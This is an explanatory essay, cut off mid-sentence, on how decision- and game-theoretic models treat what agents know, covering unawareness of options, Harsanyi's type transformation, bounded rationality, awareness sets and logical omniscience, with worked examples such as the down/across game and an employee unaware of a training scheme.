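# How much formal models should assume that agents know, and how to represent unforeseen actions

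## What does a formal model assume that its agents know?

A formal model of an agent describes a choice mathematically. It lists the agent's possible actions and the possible results of each, assigns a value to every result, and gives a rule for choosing an action. Decision theory covers a single agent in an uncertain world, while game theory covers several agents, or players, whose results depend on one another's choices. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use both theories to explain what people do or to work out what a rational agent should do.

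A modeller has to decide how much the agents in a model know. Modellers often do this without saying so. For instance, they list the possible actions and then assume that the agent knows the whole list. Real agents overlook options, both their own and their rivals', which is a problem for the standard models.

### The parts of a decision problem

The usual layout goes back to Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with a walk in uncertain weather. *States* are the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as rain or no rain. *Outcomes* are the good or bad things that happen to the agent. An *action* assigns an outcome to every state: going out without an umbrella gives a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. The agent also has a probability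 P(s) for each state and a number u, the utility, for how much it values each outcome. It rates an action f by its expected utility,

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

which means: multiply the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use a case based on Australian pest control in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting the plants by hand.

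| | Moth eats the cactus | Moth does not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | cactus eradicated | cactus thrives, resources wasted |
| Carry on by hand | cactus thrives | cactus thrives |

Suppose she gives the first column a probability of 0.75. The utilities, invented for illustration, are 10 for eradication, 0 for a thriving cactus and −2 for a thriving cactus with resources wasted. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7, and carrying on has an expected utility of 0, so she releases the moth.

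This small model makes three kinds of assumption about what the conservationist knows or believes. First, she has in mind every possibility listed in the rows and columns, and no others. Second, she has a belief about the columns, represented by the 0.75. Third, the modeller credits her with certain inferences, which are the easiest of the three to miss. On the usual requirement, as Steele and Stefánsson state it, she has a probability for every proposition that can be built from her basic ones with "and", "or" and "not", and these probabilities obey the probability calculus. Every tautology must get probability 1, so she has to recognise every tautology she can express, however long it would take to check. This is one part of the assumption of logical omniscience, which is that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

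Decision theorists have gradually attributed more of the decision problem to the agent. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory from the 1940s, the utilities are the agent's own, but the probabilities are given, like the odds of a lottery. Savage, and later the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, used the agent's own probabilities as well. But as Steele and Stefánsson point out, the states and outcomes remained fixed parts of the problem. With Savage's mathematics, the list of states and outcomes could contain everything logically possible, only what the modeller recognises, or only what the agent recognises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the last reading is better if the theory is meant to describe how the agent reasons, since the agent may be unaware of items on the other two lists.

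### Game trees and the down/across game

When there is more than one agent, a game tree replaces the table. Each point in the tree corresponds to a history, the sequence of moves that leads to it. The tree shows which player moves at each point (or whether chance does), which moves are available, and the payoff for each player at the end of every path. It also marks *information sets*, which are groups of points that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. For example, when two people write down sealed bids, the second does not know what the first has written. The same moves must be available at every point in an information set, because otherwise the player could use the difference to tell the points apart.

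*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts with a very small game tree, which this report calls the down/across game. Player A moves first and can end the game with "down" or pass the move to B with "across". B then chooses "down" or "across", which ends the game.

| Path of play | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A plays "down" | 1 | 1 |
| A plays "across", B plays "across" | 0 | 2 |
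| A plays "across", B plays "down" | 2 | 3 |

Each player sees everything that has happened before its turn, so each information set holds a single point. Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, reasoning from the last move to the first. If B gets to move, "down" gives B 3 and "across" gives B 2, so B plays "down". A can work this out, so it compares 2 from "across" with 1 from "down" and plays "across". B then plays "down", so A gets 2 and B gets 3.

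The pair of choices is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. In a second Nash equilibrium, A plays "down" and B plans to play "across". B loses nothing by this plan because B's turn never comes, and A is right to play "down" if B would respond to the alternative with "across". Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because B would not carry out the plan if B's turn came.

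The tree contains the same three kinds of knowledge. The moves list the possibilities. The information sets, together with the probabilities of any chance moves, determine what a player can believe about its position in the tree. The inferences are part of solving the game, since A has to reason as B would and compare B's two payoffs.

### Common knowledge of the game

A's argument for "across" requires A to know that B can play "down", that B gets 3 for it and only 2 for the alternative, and that B will take the larger payoff. Longer games require more knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through a four-move centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or go on. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once. This conclusion requires both players to have third-order knowledge of the game (everyone knows that everyone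 knows that everyone knows it), and the first player to have a further layer of knowledge.

Modellers usually assume all the layers at once. A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if each member knows it. If every student in a class has privately heard that the instructor will be late, this is mutual knowledge, though each may think that nobody else has heard. Once a student announces it to the class, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, and the fact becomes *common knowledge*. Let K¹(E) be the event that everyone knows E, and for m > 1 let Kᵐ(E) be the event that everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(E). E is common knowledge when Kᵐ(E) holds for every m. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave an influential mathematical one in 1976.

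When a game is common knowledge, the players, moves, information sets and payoffs in its tree are all common knowledge. Halpern and Rêgo observe that in the ordinary use of game trees, the modeller and all the players understand the game in the same way, and this too is common knowledge. Everyone therefore has the same list of moves. In the standard formalism, whatever follows from a commonly known fact is also commonly known, so two people with common knowledge of the rules of chess would have common knowledge of how a perfectly played game ends.

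### What Harsanyi's method relaxes

A model cannot reasonably assume that two firms have common knowledge of the game if they have never seen each other's accounts. Until the 1960s, game theory had little to offer for such cases. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the difficulty to a regress of expectations. If firm 1 does not know firm 2's costs, its best price depends on what it expects those costs to be. It also depends on what firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect about firm 1's costs, and so on through further layers of expectations.

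Harsanyi's way out was to add a lottery at the start. Before the firms choose prices, chance draws a *type* for each of them. A firm's type fixes its costs and financial resources, and also how much it has found out about its rival. Each firm sees its own type and not the other's, but both know the probabilities with which the lottery draws the types. The enlarged game is common knowledge again. What was ignorance of the rules has become ignorance of how a known lottery came out, and standard methods can handle that. (In most of the work Harsanyi takes the players' beliefs to derive from one shared distribution; the third part also covers beliefs that do not fit together in this way.)

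The method seems to cover ignorance about moves too. If a strategy may or may not be available to a player, Harsanyi treats it as always available, but with an extremely low payoff in the cases where the player cannot really use it. In the down/across game, suppose A is not sure whether B can play "down". With probability p, chance draws an able B, who has the payoffs in the table. Otherwise it draws a blocked B, who would get −100 from "down". The able B plays "down" and the blocked B plays "across", so playing "across" is worth 2p to A on average. Stopping gives A a sure 1, so A plays "across" if p is greater than ½.

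Under this recoding, a payoff of −100 keeps B away from "down" only if B avoids terrible payoffs. Stuart and Hu (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, remark that the method therefore appears to rely on rational players, or even on a common belief that the players are rational. That makes it awkward for studying what happens when players are not rational.

Harsanyi pools every strategy that any participant thinks a player might have, and then assumes that all participants know the pooled list. He argues that this loses no generality, because a doubt about whether a strategy is available can be expressed as a doubt about payoffs. This works for a player who has such doubts, but not for one who has never thought of the strategy. If B knows about "down" and A has never thought of it, the pooled list includes "down", and Harsanyi's method therefore treats A as knowing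 about it. The method relaxes assumptions about what players know about payoffs, about each other's information and about whether a move will work, but it still assumes that everyone is aware of every move.

### Uncertainty, unawareness and unfinished reasoning

An agent can fail to know something in different ways. Someone who leaves the house without a forecast does not know whether it will rain. This is *uncertainty*, because the person is aware of both possibilities but cannot say which is true. A customer whose new kettle has broken may throw it away because it never occurs to them that they could complain. Halpern and Rêgo note that some companies count on this *unawareness*, in which the customer holds no belief about complaints at all, not even that one is unlikely to succeed. An amateur chess player who knows every rule may move a bishop without seeing that the move loses the queen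 three turns later. This player knows all the available moves and needs no further information, but has not computed the consequence.

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception and uncertainty as a lack of information. He compares unawareness with two conditions familiar to economists. Under *risk*, an agent can put probabilities on all the relevant possibilities. Under *ambiguity*, it has them all in mind but struggles to put probabilities on them. An unaware agent does not have them all in mind. One person can be in several of these conditions at once. In an example Schipper uses, shares in a firm stand at $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Each is uncertain whether the event they know of will happen and unaware of the other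 event.

The line between unawareness and unfinished reasoning is less clear, and writers draw it in different places. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could bring that possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so a moment of absent-mindedness counts as limited awareness just as much as the lack of a scientific concept does. Halpern and Rêgo also consider reading "unaware" as "unable to compute", with chess as their example. Part of the reason for these differences is historical. According to Schipper, computer scientists came to the subject looking for a way around logical omniscience, and economists came to it through lack of conception. The distinction may not matter much for predicting a single choice, since a possibility that the agent leaves out has no effect on the choice, whatever the reason. It does matter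 for working out what would change the choice. The chess player may need only an hour alone at the board, while the customer needs to get the idea of a complaint from somewhere, such as a sign saying "Complaints".

Lastly, people sometimes suspect that there are possibilities they haven't thought of, without being able to say which. This is called *awareness of unawareness*. Halpern and Rêgo imagine one side in a war that cannot conceive of the enemy's new technology but believes the enemy has some move it hasn't thought of, and so sues for peace.

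### Learning and discovery

An agent's list of possibilities can change in two ways. In *learning*, the agent rules out possibilities it had already considered. Suppose the conservationist thinks a drought is as likely as not, and gives the moth a 0.6 chance of eating the cactus in a drought and a 0.9 chance otherwise. Her overall probability is the average, 0.75. If she then hears that a drought is coming, she rules out the states without one and moves to 0.6, the probability she had already assigned for a drought. With the utilities used above, releasing the moth is then worth 5.2 instead of 7.

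In *discovery*, the agent adds a new possibility. It may occur to the conservationist that the moth could eat native plants and become a pest itself. Her table had no such outcome, so she had no probability or utility for it. Suppose she now assigns a utility of −20 to a dead cactus with a moth plague, and a probability q to that outcome if the moth eats the cactus. If we also assume that she keeps her probability of 0.75 that the moth eats the cactus, the value of releasing the moth is 7 − 22.5q, which falls below the value of carrying on by hand once q exceeds about 0.31. A discovery can also add a row to the table, as when she thinks of a targeted chemical to use instead of the moth. The general term for such a change in what an agent considers is *awareness growth*.

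### When B's "down" never occurs to A

Suppose the players in the down/across game have the payoffs in the table, and B knows both of its moves, but A has never thought of B's "down". A believes that playing "across" would lead to B's "across" and a payoff of 0, while playing "down" would give it 1. A therefore plays "down", and both players get 1, whereas informed players would have got 2 and 3. A has made no mistake in reasoning. It would play "across" if it knew that B was going to play "down", but as Halpern and Rêgo put it, A "cannot even contemplate this possibility".

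An A who is unaware of B's move "down" can behave the same way as an A who is aware of it. An A who thinks there is a 0.4 chance that B can make the move also plays "down", because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1. So might an A who sees the whole tree but has not compared B's payoffs of 3 and 2, and assumes that B will go across. These agents respond differently to being told that B is certainly able to play "down". The doubtful A changes its choice because the statement rules out a case it had considered. The unaware A discovers a move it did not know about. The A who has not compared the payoffs learns nothing new and only needs to compare them.

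Harsanyi's framework can represent the doubtful A, but a single ordinary tree can't represent the unaware A, because it would have to include B's "down" for B and omit it for A. Halpern and Rêgo therefore use several trees, one for the modeller and one for each game that some player takes to be the real one.

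## How much knowledge should a modeller give the agents?

In the down/across game, a modeller who assumes that A knows all of B's moves predicts that A will play "across", and one who lets A overlook B's "down" predicts that A will play "down". Economists have mostly made the first assumption. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) spells out what it involves for a single agent. The "rational man" of economic theory is fully aware of his alternatives, and he neither invents nor discovers new ones. He can rank all his alternatives and do any calculation without a mistake, and his choice doesn't depend on how the options are worded. Hardly anyone believes that real people are like this, so the assumption needs a defence other than realism.

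### The case for generous knowledge

The traditional defence is that economists care about what people choose, not how they came to choose it. An expert billiard player does not solve equations for the paths of the balls, but he plays much as if he did, and the equations predict his shots. Rubinstein's example is a consumer who always spends a fraction α of her income on one good and the rest on another, perhaps out of habit. She buys exactly what she would if she were maximising the utility function x₁^α · x₂^(1−α), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. An economist can therefore predict her purchases from the function even if she does no calculation.

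This *as-if defence* works exactly when the agent's choices from every possible menu of options are consistent. Choices are consistent if, whenever the agent picks x from a menu, it also picks x from any smaller menu drawn from the same options that still contains x. Rubinstein proves that an agent's choices are consistent if and only if some fixed ranking of the options would produce them.

An unaware agent can meet this condition. If it never thinks of option z and otherwise takes its favourite from the menu, an economist can describe it as knowing about z and ranking it last. This description fails when the agent's attention depends on the menu. Rubinstein describes someone who looks only at the first and last items in a list and takes the better one. If she prefers b to a and a to c, and the list is alphabetical, she picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}, and no single ranking produces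 both choices.

For firms, economists often add the argument that competition makes those that happen on profitable methods grow and the others close. But competition can only select among methods that some firm has tried, so it is no reason to assume that firms know about a method none of them has thought of.

Learning is another reason to assume that agents know a lot. As Weibull (2000) recounts in *Testing game theory*, John Nash's 1950 dissertation contained two interpretations of his theory. In the one that became standard, rational players play the game once, with common or mutual knowledge of everything relevant. In the other, people play repeatedly and need not know the whole structure of the game, provided they learn from experience how well their own strategies do. An equilibrium is then the point at which learning stops. On this view, a modeller of a long-established market can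 assume that the traders are well informed, because they have had time to learn.

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, objects that this reasoning fails if players discover actions as they play. Someone who discovers a rival's move plays a different game the next time, so behaviour can't settle down in a single game until the discoveries end. Players may also never learn from experience what they are missing. The unaware A in the down/across game could play a thousand rounds without seeing B go "down", because A always stops at the first move.

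Rubinstein also worries that rationality may be less an assumption about people than a minimum of discipline for modellers. Without it, infinitely many plausible models could explain the same social phenomenon, and the choice among them would seem arbitrary. In a review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly argues that an ideal optimiser has one course of action, while agents who follow simpler procedures have about as many as there are procedures.

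In the down/across game, a modeller who assumes full knowledge and backward induction predicts a single path, "across" and then "down". If the modeller can delete even one move from one player's awareness, every path has an explanation and the model predicts nothing. If A stops the game, the modeller can say that A has not thought of B's "down". If both players go across, the modeller can say that B has not thought of "down" and that A wrongly supposed B had.

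This is a real danger, but the full-knowledge model has the same weakness when there is only one choice to explain. As Rubinstein notes, a modeller can always explain a single choice by saying that the agent liked that option best. The theory rules something out only when the same ranking has to explain choices from many menus. A modeller can restrict awareness in a similar way, by deciding what the agent is aware of before looking at its choices and changing this only when the agent comes across something new. Researchers can also check awareness directly, for instance by asking customers whether they know that they can complain. Asking makes customers aware of the option, so researchers would have to ask different customers from the ones whose behaviour they want to predict.

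### The case for giving less

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle objected in 1972 that game theory's theoretical frame excludes surprise, which he called "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war" (quoted in Schipper). It also excludes novelty, he argued, because the rules can never turn out to differ from what a player thought they were. Each player is assumed to know everything that can happen, "like a chess player of super-human intellectual range".

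Ordinary game theory allows a mild kind of surprise. A general may give an attack through the eastern pass a probability of 1 per cent and then see it happen. But the general's strategy already includes a response, because a strategy specifies a move for every information set. Shackle's complaint is about an attack that nobody planned for because it was not in the tree. He is right about models with a single tree known to all the players, but that doesn't show that every formal model must have this fault. Schipper replies that games with unaware players can represent surprise and novelty.

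Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of *bounded rationality* in the 1950s, argued from how people actually decide. In a 1996 letter that Rubinstein prints in the book, Simon traced the idea to his observations of budgeting in the city government of Milwaukee. He wanted economists to build limits on human knowledge and computing ability into their models. (For some kinds of knowledge there are even proofs that no agent could have it, however able.)

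One of Simon's alternatives is *satisficing*, in which the agent goes through the options in some order and takes the first that is good enough. Rubinstein illustrates it with an employer who tests job candidates. Suppose her minimum grade is 70 and the candidates, in alphabetical order, would score 60, 75 and 90. She hires the second candidate and never tests the third. She did not need to know at the start who was on the list or how long it was. If she always uses the same order, her choices are consistent in the sense above, so the as-if defence still applies. If she takes short lists alphabetically and long ones by date of application, her choices are often inconsistent.

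Simon and Rubinstein agreed that people have these limits but disagreed about how much evidence modellers need. Simon wrote that economists had enough models and needed evidence about which ones were worth building. Rubinstein answered that some evidence is necessary, because there are so many ways to depart from full rationality, but that it need only confirm a model's basic ingredients. Simon's demand helps answer the worry about arbitrary models. Evidence about what people notice can limit a modeller's choices, as the assumption of full knowledge does, and unlike that assumption it may be accurate.

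Leonard Savage's theory, which supplies the usual table of states and outcomes, assumes that the agent decides in advance what to do in every circumstance that could arise. Savage illustrated this with the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or play a game of chess in this way. He therefore limited the theory to *small worlds*. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world as one where you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

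Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains the restriction by noting that Savage's axioms make an agent's decisions consistent with one another but do not make its beliefs accurate. Savage valued consistency because working towards it tests a person's judgement. She starts with snap opinions, imagines learning various things, notices where her opinions would then conflict, and revises them until they fit. Savage did this himself after the economist Maurice Allais caught him giving inconsistent answers to a set of choices. The process works only if she can consider in advance everything she might later learn. If she later learns something she left out, she may have good reason to think again instead of updating her probabilities as planned. Binmore reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to use the theory where such a survey is impossible.

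Binmore also remarks that a game is a small world almost by definition, which is true for the modeller, who has listed every move and payoff. The world can still be large for the player, as in Savage's example of chess, where a person knows all the rules but cannot survey everything that might happen. A picnic has the further problem that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Savage's warning thus covers both unfinished reasoning and unawareness. A modeller who writes a small-world model for people in a large world assumes they know the results of work that they have not done and perhaps could not do.

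### A game as the players see it

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that a game should describe the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, rather than the physical situation. These factors "need not necessarily represent the physical rules of the world".

The list of actions should therefore contain only the moves that the players have in mind, including any that they wrongly believe are possible. Two shopkeepers setting prices could also burn down each other's shops, but if this never occurs to them, a model of their pricing can leave it out without loss. If two armies both wrongly believe that soldiers can ford a river, a model of their manoeuvres should include the crossing. Full awareness is then a less bold assumption, because the modeller has listed only the actions that the players had in mind.

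The first difficulty is that players may see the situation differently, as A and B do in the down/across game, in which case one tree is not enough. The second is that the physical rules still determine what happens. If an army tries to cross the ford, its soldiers drown, whatever their commanders believed. So a modeller who wants to predict the outcome must describe the actual situation as well as the players' view of it.

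The second difficulty matters less to Rubinstein, who sees game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. In the 1998 book he lists four possible aims for economic theory: to predict, to give advice, to sharpen economists' intuitions, and to find connections between the concepts we use to think about economic life. He adopts the last aim and attributes the first two to Simon. Much of their disagreement about how to model limited knowledge comes from this difference in aims.

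### An employee who has never heard of the training scheme

Suppose an employee can spend her evenings resting, which is worth 0 to her, or working overtime, which is worth 1. Her firm also has a training scheme. Counting the later pay rise and the effort, it would be worth 3 to her, but she has never heard of it. (The numbers are invented.)

A modeller who wants to *predict* her behaviour should leave training off her list. The model then correctly predicts that she will choose overtime. With training on the list, it predicts that she will enrol. A defender of the as-if approach could keep training on the list and suppose that her dislike of classrooms lowers the value of training to her by 3, to 0. That model also predicts overtime. The two explanations give different predictions when the firm changes something.

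| What the firm does | She knows of the scheme but dislikes classrooms | She has never heard of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a bonus worth 2 for trainees, and mentions it only on the scheme's own web page | She enrols, since 2 is more than 1 | She keeps working overtime |
| Emails all staff a description of the scheme, with no bonus | She keeps working overtime | She enrols, since 3 is more than 1 |

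The as-if model is therefore safe only while nothing changes what she is aware of. The time span matters too. If colleagues who have taken the course talk about it at lunch, she will probably hear of it eventually, so a modeller predicting enrolment five years from now may do well to assume that everyone knows about it.

A modeller who knows about the scheme and wants to advise her should put it on the list, compare 3 with 1, and tell her to enrol. If the modeller listed only the options she had in mind, the advice would be to work overtime, which she was going to do anyway. The shorter list is still the right one for judging whether she reasoned well. She made no mistake in preferring overtime to rest, although she ended up 2 worse off than she could have been. Someone writing a careers guide doesn't know what her firm offers, so he can only suggest something that she could do without knowing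 it either, such as asking the personnel office once a year what training is available.

Someone designing rules needs both lists. Suppose there are 100 employees like her, of whom 30 have heard of the scheme and enrolled. A personnel director who assumes that everyone knows about it will read the other 70 as refusals, and may raise the bonus or close the scheme. A director who keeps track of awareness will email those 70 to tell them about it. Assuming full awareness also distorts judgements about welfare. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, point out that people may not see the alternatives as the modeller does. They describe someone who gets two candidates' files in a pile and picks the top one because of its position. An observer who assumes that he read the files will conclude that he prefers that candidate. It would be the same mistake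 to conclude from how the employee spends her evenings that she prefers overtime to training.

The designer may also need to consider who benefits from an employee's ignorance. A manager whose budget pays for training courses might be happy for employees not to know about them. A law requiring firms to offer training would then achieve little unless it also required them to tell their staff about it.

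### When is an action an option?

Was training ever one of the employee's options? She was eligible, and we can suppose that a two-line email would have enrolled her. In one sense she could have enrolled, but she could not have decided to.

Moore (1985), in *A formal theory of knowledge and action*, took up a related problem in artificial intelligence, where most work on planning assumed that the agent knew everything relevant. He argued that an agent must check whether it has the information to carry out its plan, as well as whether the physical prerequisites are in place. It must also be able to work out how to get information it lacks. For example, a colleague who has heard of the scheme but does not know whom to write to can't enrol yet, but she can plan to ask at reception and then write to the right person. The unaware employee cannot make even this plan, because she has no idea that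 the scheme exists.

Logicians distinguish *causal ability* from *epistemic ability*, which requires knowledge. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, illustrate the difference with a face-down deck of 52 cards. A person asked to pick the queen of diamonds has the causal ability to do so, since one of the available cards is the queen. She lacks the epistemic ability because she does not know which one. Write [i stit]φ for "agent i sees to it that φ", K for "i knows that", and ◇ for "it is possible that". Three formulas then separate the cases:

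- ◇[i stit]φ: some action open to i guarantees φ. This is true of the card picker, with φ standing for "she has picked the queen".
- K◇[i stit]φ: i knows that some action open to her guarantees φ. This is also true, because she knows that the queen is in the deck.
- ◇K[i stit]φ: i could act in a way that she knew would guarantee φ. This is false unless, say, she knows that the queen has a bent corner.

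Duijf and colleagues use the last formula for epistemic ability. The more usual analysis uses *action types*, general ways of acting such as "take the top card", and requires that there be a type the agent knows will guarantee the outcome. They prove that one can convert any model with action types into one without them, in which the shorter formula gives the same results.

Even this formula can give the wrong answer for the employee. In standard epistemic logic, an agent knows whatever is true in all the situations she cannot tell apart from the actual one. If the modeller includes the training scheme in all of those situations, the employee counts as knowing that the email would enrol her, although she has never thought of it. She therefore also counts as having the epistemic ability to enrol. The modeller has to add a separate requirement that she is aware of the action.

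The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, finds a puzzle in how we judge what people ought to do given their limited information. Such a judgement seems to depend only on the agent's own perspective, but it also seems to imply that she can do what she ought to do. Together these suggest that her evidence must settle what she is able to do, but often it doesn't. The problem gets worse if "she ought to do this" also implies that nothing better is available. Overtime looks like the right choice given what the employee knew, but her evidence did not establish that she had no better option, and in fact she had one.

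Schwarz solves this by describing the options more narrowly. He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which, so she should give A. "Cure the patient" is not a suitable option for her, even though she knows that one of the things she can do would cure him. Suppose that someone has secretly put drug C in drug A's package. Jill can no longer give drug A, but she can still give the drug in that package, and she ought to do so given her information. Yet she might be unable to do even that, since she might have a seizure before she opens the package. Schwarz concludes that the basic options are something like tryings, which he calls "willings".

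He then asks how an agent could always know which willings are available to it, and answers by sketching a robot. The robot chooses among primitive motor commands such as X₁, X₂ and X₃. Its database contains beliefs about what each command is likely to do, such as that X₂ usually raises the left arm but presses it against a wall if one is in the way. The robot always knows which commands it has because its designer built in the list, but it learns what they do by trial and error. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed people in roughly this way, though he calls the sketch severely idealised and the willings themselves useful fictions.

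If this is right, the employee had every basic option she needed, since she could press each key in the email. She lacked the belief that pressing certain keys in a certain order would get her onto a course. The gap is then in her beliefs about the effects of her actions rather than in her list of actions, but it is still there. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character messages, and she isn't going to consider them one by one. Schwarz doesn't suppose that people consciously deliberate in this way either. A diner chooses between pizza and pasta and leaves the movements of the tongue and lips to lower-level processes. At the diner's level, the options are things like "order the pasta" or "enrol in the course", and a person can fail to think of one. Most economic models also describe choices at this level, so the modeller still has to decide which of these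 options the agent has in mind.

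## What can an agent with limited computing power come to know?

An agent that has an option in mind may still be unable to work out where it leads. The standard formal model of knowledge ignores this limit. As in the case of the unaware employee, an agent knows a sentence p, written Kp, if p is true in every situation it considers possible. Logicians call these situations *possible worlds*. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give two rules that follow from this definition:

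- (Kp ∧ K(p → q)) → Kq: an agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q.
- If p is a logical truth, then Kp: an agent knows every logical truth.

The first rule holds because q is true in any world where p and "p implies q" are both true. The second holds because logical truths are true in every world. If p logically implies q, then "p implies q" is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. An agent that knows p therefore also knows q, by the first rule, and this property is called logical omniscience.

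The number 8,051 is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. This follows from the rules of multiplication, so in the model every pupil who knows the rules also knows the two factors. A real pupil who tries dividing by the primes in order finds the first factor at the 23rd division. If a 100-digit number is the product of two 50-digit primes, the same method takes more than 10⁴⁶ divisions. Faster methods can factor longer numbers, but any agent with finite time has a limit. The same goes for working out a perfect game of chess from the rules.

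Assuming that agents are logically omniscient sometimes defeats the purpose of a model. Suppose a modeller wants to find out whether a code protects a message, and breaking the code requires factoring a large number. A logically omniscient eavesdropper already knows the factors, so the code fails in the model however good it is.

### Explicit and implicit knowledge

The best-known repair comes from Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, a preliminary report that they followed with a full paper in 1988. They kept the possible worlds and added a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, writes the result with three symbols:

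- Lp, the agent *implicitly knows* p: p is true in every world it considers possible.
- Ap, the agent is *aware of* p: p is in its awareness set.
- Kp, the agent *explicitly knows* p: both Lp and Ap hold.

The old definition of knowledge now covers only implicit knowledge. If the pupil's awareness set contains the rules of multiplication but not the sentence "83 divides 8,051", she knows the sentence implicitly but not explicitly. Once she has done the division, the modeller can add the sentence to the set.

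A modeller may put any sentences into the awareness set. Schipper mentions people who read a list of search results from the top and stop at the first good one. To capture the effect of the order, a modeller could make the agent aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p". This freedom leaves the theory with little content. Halpern and Pucella prove that if the agent must consider at least one world possible, the sentences it knows must be consistent with one another, but it can still miss any of their consequences. If the agent may consider no world possible, the sentences need not even be consistent. The modeller therefore has to explain where the awareness set comes from.

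Economists usually also assume that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic proposition in it. This works well for the customer who has never thought of complaining, but it doesn't help with the chess player, who has every piece and square in mind. In the model, she is therefore aware of every sentence about them and explicitly knows the best move. In Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, an economist in an invented dinner conversation calls this kind of unawareness bounded perception, not bounded rationality.

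The same economist doubts that implicit knowledge makes sense. Schipper had earlier compared it to Isaac Newton saying "I know the theory of relativity but unfortunately I am not aware of it". An agent cannot consciously reason with such knowledge, so it is hard to see how anyone could detect it in her choices. One could define it as what she would know if she became aware of the sentence, but becoming aware changes her state of mind and perhaps also what she knows. Testing for implicit knowledge can also make it explicit, because the pupil will do the division if a teacher asks her whether 83 divides 8,051.

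A computer scientist at the dinner replies that implicit knowledge is a useful notion for people who design computer networks. The designer knows what information each machine holds, and so knows what follows from it, whether or not the machine has computed it yet. The notion also allows a controlled comparison. If two states of mind have the same implicit knowledge and differ only in awareness, any difference in behaviour must come from awareness. The economist likes this comparison but points out that Fagin and Halpern's models need not contain such a pair of states. Belardinelli and Schipper get such pairs from a different type of model, which has several descriptions of the world, some richer than others. They derive implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge.

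The objection is much stronger for Newton than for the pupil, because implicit knowledge is easy enough to interpret when the agent has a procedure that would make it explicit. The pupil has a method for deriving the factors from the rules in 23 steps, but Newton could not have reached relativity by working out the consequences of what he knew. Schipper accepts in a footnote that his criticism is "not entirely fair" when the subject is limited reasoning.

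### Knowing what a procedure can compute

In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed *algorithmic knowledge*, in which the modeller gives the agent a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any sentence. The agent knows p exactly when the procedure returns "Yes" for p. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure *sound* if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds.

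Suppose a teacher asks the pupil whether certain numbers are composite (not prime), and the pupil is willing to try dividing only by the 15 primes below 50. For 8,049 her procedure returns "Yes", because 3 divides it. For 97 it returns "No", because a composite number that small would have a prime factor below 50. For 8,051 it returns "?", because none of the 15 primes divides it but a larger one might.

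Halpern and Pucella use the same idea for an eavesdropper who can split joined messages apart but can decode a message only with its key. She does not know the contents of a coded message when she first intercepts it, but if she later intercepts the key, her procedure can derive them, and she then knows them. The modeller must know roughly what procedure she uses. Someone who only wants to estimate the chance that she has read the message may do better with awareness sets, including the message in her set in some worlds and leaving it out in others.

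The pupil's own doubt is harder to represent. She thinks 8,051 may be prime, but there is no possible world in which it is. Halpern and Pucella recommend *impossible worlds* for such cases. These worlds break the laws of logic or arithmetic, but the agent has not noticed this and treats them as possible. The pupil can then give a probability of 0.3 to a world where 8,051 is prime and 0.7 to one where it is composite. But impossible worlds need not obey any laws. A sentence and its negation may both be true in one of them, so the pupil's probabilities for the two can add up to more than 1. In the most general version, the probability of a single sentence only has to lie between 0 and 1.

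### When thinking costs more than it gains

Even an agent that could find the answer may be right not to look for it. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, build the cost of computing into a game. Each player chooses a program instead of an action. (They use Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.) The program takes in the player's private information and returns an action. Each program also has a complexity, a number that can stand for its running time, its use of memory or its length. For a single agent without private information, the expected utility of a program M is

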